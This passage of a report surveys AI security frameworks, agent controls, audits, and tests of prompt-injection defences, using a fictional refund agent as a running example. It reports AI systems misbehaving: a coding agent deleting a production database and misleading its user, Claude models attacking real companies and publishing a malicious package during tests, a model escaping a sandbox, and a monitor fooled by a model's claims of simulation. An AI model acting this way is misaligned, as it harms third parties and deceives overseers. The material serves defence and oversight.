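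Some of their mappings are also sparse. They write that the attack surface for model poisoning is potentially very large, and they recommend restricting access and testing continually. But the only control they list for model poisoning is SR-3, which covers the supply chain.

Pötsch made a similar comparison in Germany between the three-layer framework written for ENISA and the BSI's IT-Grundschutz, a detailed catalogue that German organisations use to implement ISO/IEC 27001. Each IT-Grundschutz module covers the threats and requirements for one subject, such as backups or cloud services. Pötsch collected common uses of AI, described the infrastructure they need, and tried to represent each part of that infrastructure with modules from the 2023 edition.

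Many modules worked without changes, including those on data protection, backups, outsourcing and general software. AI governance, data, the AI model and the AI platform each needed a module of their own. Pötsch concludes that IT-Grundschutz can represent a broad range of AI systems with these four modules added.

The four new modules may contain less new material than they appear to. The method identifies assets that have no module yet, but existing controls may already address the threats to those assets. The proposed data module, for instance, covers protection against unauthorised access, loss and manipulation, which is ordinary security applied to a new kind of file. It also covers the provenance of training data. Pötsch describes the modules only in outline, so nobody can count how many of their requirements would be new.

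### Does a reinterpreted control count as new?

Sources disagree about whether existing controls cover most AI risk. NIST expects the controls for AI systems to be largely similar to those for other software, and the French agency ANSSI and its partners consider existing cyber hygiene widely effective. By contrast, Kressel and colleagues argue that existing frameworks miss what is distinctive about AI, Bregkou writes of a "governance void", and ETSI justifies its standard by the "distinct differences" between AI and traditional software.

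Both sides can cite the same documents, depending on what they count:

| Document | No ordinary counterpart | Ordinary control that needs a new reading for AI |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI standard | 8 of 72 provisions | 26 of 72 provisions |
| NIST's January outline | 0 of 11 controls | 11 of 11 controls |
| SAFE-AI | 0 controls | 100 controls |
| AI Controls Matrix v1.1 | At most 40 of 247 controls | No published count |

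If only measures without an ordinary counterpart count as new, 11% of the ETSI standard is new. If reinterpreted controls count as well, the figure is 47%:

(8 + 26) / 72 ≈ 47%

The same choice determines whether none or all of NIST's outline counts as new, so the two sides could agree on every entry in the table and still reach opposite conclusions.

People who disagree about whether AI needs new controls therefore often agree on what an engineer should do. For example, someone who thinks existing controls are sufficient would file the record of public training data under SR-4, while ETSI gives it a separate provision. Either way, the developer should have a list of web addresses and dates.

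Labelling a control as an AI control affects who notices the work. A developer could apply SR-4 conscientiously to servers and software libraries for years without thinking to keep provenance records for web pages, so the list of web addresses wouldn't exist. A separate AI provision makes this mistake less likely. But a company that adopts a separate catalogue may have to document its password policy and backups a second time, because most of the AI Controls Matrix repeats what such a company already does.

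People still disagree about whether a reinterpreted control works. Kressel and colleagues list input validation among the controls for indirect prompt injection, so the threat counts as having a control in a mapping study. But if David C of the UK National Cyber Security Centre is right to doubt that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix, a company could apply SI-10 exactly as SAFE-AI recommends and still be vulnerable.

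## Which controls do AI agents need?

An AI agent needs the same software updates and backups as any other system, plus limits on how it uses its legitimate access. The pump manufacturer's refund agent holds a credential for the payment system and reads complaints written by strangers, and nobody reviews each of its steps. Ordinary software such as a payroll program also holds credentials, and a mail server also handles strangers' text, but unlike the agent, neither decides what to do next based on what it has just read.

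### Permissions written for people and fixed programs

Most access rules assume that the user is either a person or a program with fixed behaviour. An employee with permission to delete a database usually understands when not to, and works slowly enough for a colleague to notice a mistake. A fixed program can hold the same permission for years without using it, because nothing in its code tells it to delete anything. An AI agent chooses its actions as it runs, so it may use any permission it holds, in a combination nobody planned, and at the speed of software.

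Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a security vendor's guide, describes a 2025 case in which a coding agent deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The agent then misled its user about whether the data could be recovered. It evidently had permission to delete the database, so an access check would not have stopped it.

Agents also strain the solution-specific layer. A filter that checks one prompt or one answer at a time can miss harm that builds up over many steps. If each step has a probability p of a harmful mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one in a task of n steps is

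1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an agent has a 0.1% chance of making a mistake at each step, and mistakes are independent, it has about an 18% chance of making at least one in 200 steps. Real mistakes aren't independent, since an agent that has misunderstood its task tends to repeat the error, but a longer task still gives it more chances to make one. Companies already let agents run code and start other automated processes, often without human oversight, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* (2025).

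### Identity and permissions

Each AI agent needs its own identity, even when an employee's account would work. If the refund agent used the sales manager's account, the payment log would list every refund under the manager's name, and the company couldn't switch off the agent without locking the manager out. Saul (2026), who manages an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advises companies to list a system's non-human identities before anything goes wrong. These include service accounts, the keys that programs use as passwords, and tokens that let one program act for another.

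The next step is to narrow what the identity can do. An agent usually acts for someone, so its permissions should be no wider than the overlap of three sets:

allowed = agent's permissions ∩ requester's permissions ∩ needs of the task

Suppose the refund agent may refund any order, a customer may act only on their own orders, and the complaint concerns one pump. A small program can give the agent a credential that only allows it to refund that order, up to the price paid, and that expires after ten minutes. An instruction hidden in the complaint can't make the agent use this credential to refund anyone else's order, and a thief who copies the credential can't use it after it expires. The program should be conventional software, because if the model chose its own access, someone could write a complaint that persuaded it to request more than it needed.

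A customer who lies about a broken pump may still get the money back. A limit on each refund caps this loss but not the total. With a limit of €100 and 500 complaints a day, an agent that approved everything could pay out

500 × €100 = €50,000

in one day, so the company needs a daily limit as well.

### Isolation and outgoing connections

An agent that writes and runs code should do so in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment from which it can't reach the company's other systems. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends single-use infrastructure where possible. If the company destroys the sandbox after each task, a malicious file can't carry over to the next one. The document also advises organisations to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Organisations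 don't have to expect this of ordinary software such as a payroll system, which doesn't look for ways around obstacles.

Limits on outgoing connections reduce the damage if an agent goes wrong inside the sandbox. The agencies recommend a strict list of permitted destinations where possible, and a monitored gateway for any connection the agent needs. The refund agent's list contains only the order database, the payment system and the mail server. A coding agent is harder to confine because it has to download software packages from public repositories, and a list of destinations doesn't control what the agent downloads from them. EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw, also showed that a service on an approved list can forward data elsewhere.

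Mario Vuksan, whose company sells supply chain security, argues in *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026) that nearly all of the year's agent incidents involved the software supply chain. This claim seems too strong. Of the three incidents that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, described in detail in July, only one involved a software package.

### Approval, memory and logs

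Human approval works only when there are few requests. At 30 seconds each, checking all 500 refunds would take more than four hours a day, and the approver would soon stop reading them. If only the 20 largest need approval, checking them takes ten minutes. The approver should see the original complaint and the order record next to the agent's summary, because an agent deceived by a customer will probably write a misleading summary.

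Some agents also keep notes from one task to the next. A customer could tell such an agent that the company has promised refunds without a receipt. If the agent saves this as a fact, it may apply the false rule to other customers weeks later, and restarting it won't delete the note. The company can store each customer's notes separately and record a source and an expiry date for every note. It should keep the refund rules in a file that the agent can read but not change, and back up the notes so that it can restore a version without the false one.

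When an agent issues an €80 refund, the log should record the amount and time, the complaint, the notes and documents in the prompt, the permission the agent used and the person who approved the payment. The amount and time alone are of little use to an investigator. With the fuller record, the company can trace every refund that followed from one malicious message. The agent's explanation is also worth keeping, although it may not give the model's real reasons.

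### OWASP, Singapore and ISACA

In December 2025, OWASP (2025) published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, separate from its list for language model applications. More than 100 experts contributed to the agentic list. The table applies its ten categories to the refund agent.

| OWASP category | What could happen | A control that limits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | A complaint contains instructions to refund a stranger | Permission for one order only |
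| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent issues the same refund twenty times | Daily limit |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | It uses a manager's login to raise its own limit | Separate identity |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tampered plug-in copies customer data | Supplier checks; list of permitted destinations |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | It runs code hidden in an attachment | Sandbox |
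| 6. Memory and context poisoning | A false refund rule stays in its notes | Notes with a source and an expiry date |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | A forged message from a warehouse agent confirms a return | Authentication between agents |
| 8. Cascading failures | A wrong refund leads to wrong stock orders | Separate limits in each system |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | A convincing summary persuades the approver | Original complaint next to the summary |
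| 10. Rogue agents | It grants refunds just to shorten its queue | Monitoring and an off switch |

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, combines a set of controls with a checklist of secure defaults and a guide to classifying and handling data in its *Cybersecurity Recommendations for Securing AI Agents* (2026). Classifying data helps a company decide what an agent may read. It helps less with the refund agent's most dangerous permission, which concerns money instead of confidential information. Someone working through OWASP's list would get to that permission sooner but would still have to choose the settings.

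The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) is written for system owners as an addendum to the agency's 2024 guidelines on securing AI systems, so it should be used in addition to general AI security guidance. OWASP, by contrast, offers its list as a "clear starting point" for reducing the risks of agents. A small firm that took this literally could skip the underlying security controls, as a company would if it applied NIST's AI overlay without the moderate baseline.

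Sources disagree more sharply about how far ordinary controls go. A discussion paper by the Singapore agency and the research organisation FAR.AI, also called *Securing Agentic AI*, describes conventional controls as necessary but not sufficient for agents, and lists open problems that need more investment. Shah, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026)*, a guide from the security vendor Aikido, likewise writes that the new attack surfaces don't fit neatly into traditional application security. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos puts more weight on the basics, arguing in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* that long-established security fundamentals still decide the outcome when an agent gets loose. McKerchar was writing about accidents in AI model testing, the best-documented cases so far.

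Guidance on agents is also still changing. The publisher of Singapore's second document, a governance framework for agents, calls it a "living document" and is writing guidelines for testing agents, Computer Weekly reports.

### Which layer failed in Anthropic's tests?

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the internet reachable.

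Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three incidents, in which AI models reached real systems during tests. In one test, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked that company in four separate runs, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner. Claude used credentials from the scanner to get further into that company's infrastructure. In the third, an internal research model couldn't reach its fictional target and scanned about 9,000 others. It broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that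 the target was real.

In September, Anthropic added the fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task.

Several layers could have stopped these attacks:

| Layer | What went wrong | What Anthropic now requires or does |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | The internet was open by mistake | No internet by default, with a check before every evaluation |
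| Instructions | The prompt didn't state which systems were off limits | Every prompt lists targets, permitted actions and network boundaries |
| Monitoring | Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts, after the runs | A live monitor can end a run that leaves its scope |
| The model's behaviour | Claude discounted signs that its targets were real, or attacked anyway | New tests and training aimed at this behaviour |

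The safeguards that normally block cyberattacks by Claude were off because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. A month after the first disclosure, Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment.

That layer is part of ordinary security. NIST's catalogue lists blocking network traffic by default and allowing only exceptions as control SC-7(5), which is in the moderate baseline. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so the evidence so far supports McKerchar.

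Two other cases from the same summer suggest that isolation may not be enough. OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. Businesses also usually connect their agents to other systems deliberately. The refund agent, for example, can't do its job without a connection to the payment system.

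In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, but in September it concluded that Claude had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 at points in its transcript and added clearer signs that the environment was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had presented the research model's decision to stop as encouraging in July, but that model carried on in most of its reruns, so the decision may have been luck.

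Better instructions would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, which attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic now asks its partners to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). A model can discover that a claim is false and draw the wrong conclusion, as happened here.

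Monitoring can also fail. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors on the incidents, one type, which reads a model's written reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 attack because it treated the model's claims that everything was simulated as true. Anthropic's live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, though attacks are easier to catch when the designers already know about them.

The six harmful runs in the July disclosure came from a review of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that runs hundreds of thousands of evaluations should expect some harmful runs, even though a tester working by hand might never see one.

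### Incident management for uninstructed actions

NIST, NSA and CISA published their voluntary key practices on 16 October. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls them the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for model tests. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) notes a particular focus on unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards, which fits the Anthropic tests closely.

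The document extends ordinary incident management, in particular the Cybersecurity Framework and NIST's general guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues. Its ten practices follow the usual order. An organisation first prepares its technical controls and staff. It monitors for unexpected activity and checks that the monitors work. During an incident, it preserves evidence and shuts the activity down, then verifies and strengthens containment before letting the agent resume. Finally, it coordinates with affected parties, notifies the government and shares information publicly.

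The first practice includes ten technical measures, nine of them with references to existing security guidance. The exception is the advice to give agents instructions that state the scope of the task and any rules of engagement. Companies already give human penetration testers such rules before letting them attack a network.

The new part is the definition of an "SI control incident", in which the AI system is the source of the incident, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident happens to a system. In an SI control incident, an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set. Those limits can be implicit, which matters for the Anthropic cases because the prompts told Claude to attack something but didn't rule out any targets. The agencies also define a near-miss, in which an agent came close to such an incident, so an organisation can investigate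 an open network path before an agent uses it.

An agent following an attacker's instructions does not count as "uninstructed". If a customer's hidden text makes the refund agent pay a stranger, the agencies don't treat this as primarily a control incident, although it would come under goal hijack, the first entry on OWASP's list. If the agent starts granting refunds on its own to clear its queue, it is a control incident. The payments might look identical, so the company needs the log that connects each refund to the text behind it to tell the two apart.

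Japan's AI Safety Institute gives another reason to extend ordinary incident response. Investigators may not be able to see why an AI system made a decision, or control it when it behaves abnormally. If they can't tell how far the problem extends, they may shut down far more than necessary. The institute therefore adds observability and controllability as criteria for evaluating a system. Saul similarly recommends working out in advance which parts the company can isolate without breaking production. The manufacturer could withdraw the agent's permission to issue refunds but let it keep answering questions about delivery dates.

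### What about the victims?

On 3 December, Parnes (2026) objected in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the key practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". However, one of the agencies' ten practices is coordination with affected parties, and another includes a channel for third parties to report incidents to the organisation that runs the agent.

A reporting channel only helps victims who know that they were attacked and whose agent did it. When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic notified them on 27 July, three days after identifying the incidents, but the earliest attacks dated from April. Victims who haven't noticed an attack depend on the developer to search its own records and admit what happened. Because the practices are voluntary,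 they don't give victims a right to be told, to see the logs or to recover their costs.

Outside companies can still make themselves harder to break into. Anthropic reports that Claude used basic techniques in the first three incidents, such as guessing weak passwords, reading credentials from an exposed debug page and injecting SQL. Ordinary controls against human attackers would have blocked much of this. But the security company's scanner was meant to install unknown packages, so, like an agent, it needed to run in a sandbox with no useful credentials.

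## Who must follow these frameworks, and what does an audit check?

The US agencies' key practices for AI agents are voluntary, like most AI cybersecurity frameworks. An organisation has to follow a framework only if a law or a contract obliges it to, and so far few do:

| Document | Who must follow it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK code of practice | Nobody | Voluntary |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Nobody | Voluntary European standard |
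| NIST's SP 800-53 | US federal agencies | In force |
| NIST's AI overlays and Cyber AI Profile | Nobody | Voluntary guidance |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US defence authorisation act, Section 1513 | The Pentagon, and contractors once it is in their contract rules | Enacted in December 2025 |
| White House accord | Nobody, though six companies have signed it | First deadlines on 31 December |

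Lawmakers can give a voluntary document legal weight, even without a contract, by rewarding companies that follow it. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) reports that Colorado's original AI law recognised NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard for AI, as a basis for a defence in court. Colorado repealed and replaced the law in 2026, so companies that adopted either document for this reason may have lost that defence.

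ETSI's standard is voluntary, despite being called a "European standard". Estonia's standards catalogue has listed it as valid since 31 December 2025, with "None" under related directives or regulations. In January 2026, Wired-Gov reported that the UK would soon align its own voluntary code with the standard, but this would not make either document compulsory.

### How does a harmonised standard create a presumption of conformity?

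The EU AI Act is binding, but its cybersecurity requirements for AI systems, in Article 15, apply only to those it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, or because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates. The pump manufacturer's refund agent probably isn't high-risk on either ground. A company that sells software for scoring CVs would have to comply.

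Under Article 15, the provider must give the system an appropriate level of cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks such as data poisoning and evasion. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment passed in 2026, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for safety components.

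It is hard to test whether a measure is "appropriate". The company with the CV software might think that spot checks of its training data are enough, and a regulator might disagree. A harmonised standard is meant to settle such questions in advance. The European Commission asks a standards body to write detailed specifications for a legal requirement, then publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators must then presume that a system that conforms to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). A regulator can still challenge the company, but has to show what is wrong. The company may also choose not to follow the standard, but then has to justify its own measures.

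Meeting ETSI EN 304 223 doesn't create this presumption. The Commission asked two other European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI, while ETSI developed its standard from the UK code. The Official Journal doesn't list the ETSI standard under the AI Act. The company could show a regulator its ETSI paperwork, such as its model inventory and training data records, and some of this would be good evidence. It would still have to explain how the evidence shows that its system meets Article 15.

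CEN and CENELEC missed an April 2025 deadline for the standards and an extended one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The delay was one reason for postponing the Act's dates. The Commission announced the first harmonised standard, EN 18286, on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It covers quality management at companies that provide AI systems, so it doesn't settle what Article 15 requires. The other standards were still in development that month.

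The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, went out for comment in May 2026. The main chapter of the draft, published as CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), follows Article 15 closely, with measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five problems: data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws. Threats to generative AI, including large language models, get about one page, half as much as data poisoning. This seems too little, given how hard it is to stop prompt injection. The draft may not give prompt injection more space because the list in Article 15 doesn't mention it.

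The draft also leaves out most of the foundational layer. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the project, describes its subject as cybersecurity specifically for AI systems and "not conventional cybersecurity". The draft's advice on including AI in a company's general security management is in an annex that contains no requirements. NIST's overlays have a similar gap, but this one could have legal consequences. The presumption extends only to what the standard covers, so a regulator could presumably still object to a shared administrator password.

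To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that AI standards could skip the final formal vote if the consultation on a draft went well. They would then address the comments in the next version. They called this an exceptional and temporary measure. It gives companies a text to work with sooner, but a standard that regulators must presume to be adequate could contain a mistake that a commenter has already pointed out. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more transparent about how these standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

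Companies that develop general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can't use this route yet. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for these models. It points developers to a code of practice instead, but European Parliament Research notes that only a harmonised standard carries the presumption.

### American contracts and promises

In the United States, defence contracts are the clearest route to a new duty for private companies. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, enacted on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to develop a framework for the cyber and physical security of the AI it buys. The Pentagon must then write the framework into its procurement rules and into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), its programme for checking contractors' security. According to *CMMC for AI?*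 (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, the framework will cover contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon.

The Pentagon has some freedom over how strict to be, since it must weigh the requirements' costs against their benefits, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). Section 1512 of the same act required a review of how the Pentagon secures its own AI. *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, notes that the findings were due by 31 August 2026.

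A defence contract clause has more force than a voluntary code because a company that signs it makes a promise to the government. According to the law firm Freshfields, the US Justice Department reached settlements throughout 2025 with companies that had accepted existing cybersecurity clauses without making sure they complied. A supplier that treats future AI clauses as a formality would run the same risk.

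The White House accord has no such mechanism. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it on 29 September 2026. The text gave no dates, but in December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance.

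Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no set date to finish. The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because the companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. Each company will apparently write its own standards, so an auditor could confirm that a company meets them without anyone knowing whether another company's are stricter.

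Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then give them a favourable report. It could also agree to examine so little that the main risks fall outside the audit. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules on who may perform them. But the objection is reasonable, and anyone can check it against the accord's text.

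### One control in an audit

The word "audit" covers very different amounts of checking. Suppose an auditor visits the pump manufacturer and picks one control: for each complaint, the refund agent gets a credential that works for a single order. The auditor could come away with any of these findings:

| Finding | What the auditor does | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A policy exists | Reads the rule and checks who approved it | Nobody has applied the rule |
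| The control is installed | Inspects the agent's permissions and a sample of refunds | An attacker can get around the control |
| The control stopped a realistic attack | Sends complaints with hidden instructions and watches the payments | A different attack could succeed |

The policy can be in perfect order while the agent still has access to the sales manager's login, which an engineer set up for a trial and forgot to remove. Inspecting the agent's permissions should reveal this. Checking a sample of refunds might not. If 2% of refunds went out under the old login and the auditor checked 25 at random, the chance of finding at least one would be

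1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 40%

Now suppose the engineer removes the old login, and every refund goes out under a credential for one order. If the program that issues the credentials takes the order number from the agent's summary instead of the customer's order form, a complaint with hidden instructions could make the agent write down a stranger's order number. The credential would still cover exactly one order, as the policy requires, but it would be the wrong order. An auditor who looked only at permissions would pass this control, but testing it with the malicious complaint would reveal that the wrong order gets refunded.

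A successful test has limits too. If 50 malicious complaints all fail, the true success rate could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% level of confidence:

(1 − 0.058)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

This also assumes that the tester's complaints resemble those of real attackers, who can keep rewording theirs until one works.

The same distinction matters for surveys of how many companies have adopted a framework. A manager who answers "yes" to a question about least privilege may know only that the company has a policy.

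### What do the certificates cover?

A company can get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited body, typically for three years with an audit every year. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives. Dhiman stresses that the certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, whereas the AI Act regulates particular systems and the companies that sell or use them. The auditor would ask the pump manufacturer how it assesses the risks of the refund agent, who is responsible for it and what happened after the last problem. Auditors look at records as well as policies, so they may notice that a control was never installed. But they don't have to test the agent by attacking it, so a manufacturer could earn its certificate and still have the fault with the order number.

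The Cloud Security Alliance's assurance scheme, STAR for AI, builds on the AI Controls Matrix. At the entry level, a company answers a questionnaire about its controls and publishes the answers. Buyers can use these answers to compare suppliers, but the answers are self-reported. A higher level requires certification by an outside body.

AIUC-1, the certification standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), gets closer to testing whether a control works. In October 2026, AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) began offering it together with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accounting firm reports on a service provider's controls. The two organizations call the combination the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

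The two parts complement each other because AIUC-1 leaves matters such as physical security to general standards, and a SOC 2 examination can cover much of that. The more thorough type of SOC 2 report covers a period of months, so the examiner checks whether a control kept working, not just whether it was in place on the day of the visit. Desai writes that the AIUC-1 part includes technical tests of agents, repeated every quarter. Repeating them is useful because a supplier can replace the model behind an agent at any time, so a test from January might cover a model that is no longer in use by March.

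ETSI planned a separate document, TS 104 216, on assessing conformity to its own standard, but it was still in development in January 2026. Assessors need a document like this because ETSI requires AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks. Without an agreed method, one assessor might accept a written design while another might insist on a week of test attacks.

The testing chapter of the EU's draft cybersecurity standard covers red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers, and tests of resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. It also covers when in a system's life to test and how much to assume the attacker knows. If these tests stay in the final version, they would go further than a management system audit. But the section on acceptance criteria, which define a pass, is less than a page long.

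An outside auditor may never see the results either, because the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself for most of the high-risk uses on the AI Act's list, including recruitment. A regulator can ask for the documentation later. The company with the CV software would therefore design the attacks, run them and decide whether its product had passed, so precise acceptance criteria matter even more.

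### What does this cost a small firm?

An audit has fixed costs. If a certificate costs every company €20,000 a year in fees and staff time, that comes to €333 per employee at the sixty-person firm and €3.33 at a company with 6,000. Desai warns that if assurance becomes too expensive for small developers, it will leave gaps across the market. Those developers might lose customers who insist on a certificate, or sell without one to customers who don't ask for it.

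A common reply is that requirements should depend on the risk. The chatbot that can read only public brochures had an expected loss of €1,000 a year, so a €20,000 audit could not pay for itself. Even for the chatbot with payroll access, which had an expected loss of €10,000, the firm would do better to spend a few hours removing that access. But these figures include only the firm's own losses. A salary leak also harms employees, and the firm may not count this harm when it decides what to spend. This is an argument for some outside requirements, even ones a firm wouldn't choose to pay for.

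Overlapping frameworks add to the cost of compliance. Dhiman describes companies in which the security team pursues ISO/IEC 42001, engineers use NIST's framework and lawyers interpret the AI Act, and each group keeps separate inventories and risk registers. Dhiman proposes one set of controls and one store of evidence for all three, so that a log of the refund agent's payments could serve every auditor who asks for it. Dhiman acknowledges that no long-term field study or controlled experiment has validated the proposal. The saving would also be limited, because a voluntary certificate can't replace a conformity assessment under the Act.

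Firms that rent a language model complain that they can't document where its training data came from or test its weights for backdoors, so requiring them to do either would be pointless. Frameworks mostly deal with this by dividing duties between roles. Under the AI Act, most duties for a high-risk system fall on its provider, and ETSI and the Cloud Security Alliance also separate those who build models from those who use them. The firm renting the model mainly has to ask the supplier for evidence and secure what it controls itself, such as accounts, documents and agent permissions.

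A buyer that puts a general product to a new use may take on the provider's duties. If the sixty-person firm used its policy chatbot to score job applications, it would change the system's purpose to one on the AI Act's high-risk list. The firm could then count as the provider and have to show that the system met Article 15, even though it had never seen the model's training data.

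## Do AI-specific controls stop attacks in tests?

Since 2025, researchers have tested many of the AI-specific controls that catalogues recommend. Filters and specially trained models that stopped nearly every attack on a fixed list mostly failed against attackers who kept changing their approach after failures. Designs that limit what an AI agent can do with untrusted text have done better, but they make the agent less useful.

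A fair test therefore reports both the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that achieve their goal, and the task success rate, which is the share of legitimate tasks that the system still completes. A refund agent that ignored every message would have an attack success rate of zero but would also complete no legitimate tasks.

### Filters and trained models

An input filter examines text before the model reads it, and an output filter examines the answer before it goes out. Most filters are AI models trained on examples of harmless and malicious text. In adversarial training, the developer instead trains the main model on example attacks, adjusting its weights until it ignores them. Neither filters nor adversarial training are guaranteed to work against an attack that differs from the examples.

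In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated attacks that learned from each response and held a competition with more than 500 participants.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
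|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markings in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training against attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 2 | At least 76% for one; the attack also defeated the other |

Meta SecAlign, one of the trained models, had let through 2% of the attacks in a fixed test set, but attacks tailored to it had a 96% success rate. These percentages mostly count the targets that attackers eventually broke, not single attempts, and the benchmarks differed, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. On a subset of targets, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

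The test conditions favored the attackers, who could use a lot of computing power and, in the filter tests, could see the filter's confidence score, which a vendor can hide. A criminal with only a few hours might give up. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

A fixed test set overstates protection for two reasons. The attacks are public, so the developer may have trained the defence on them or on close relatives, and they don't change in response to the defence. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that an attacker who reads the response and revises the attack can learn where a defence fails. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests both kinds of attacker. Its non-adaptive attacker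 uses the same default page against every defence, while its adaptive attacker refines the attack for each defence separately, with up to ten rounds of feedback.

A statistical guarantee doesn't remove this problem. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a method that lets the operator set an upper limit on the share of attacks a filter misses. The method uses a sample to check which versions of the filter meet that limit, and looks for the one that blocks the fewest harmless messages. The guarantee holds only for attacks like those in the sample, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt or a change in the kind of messages that arrive.

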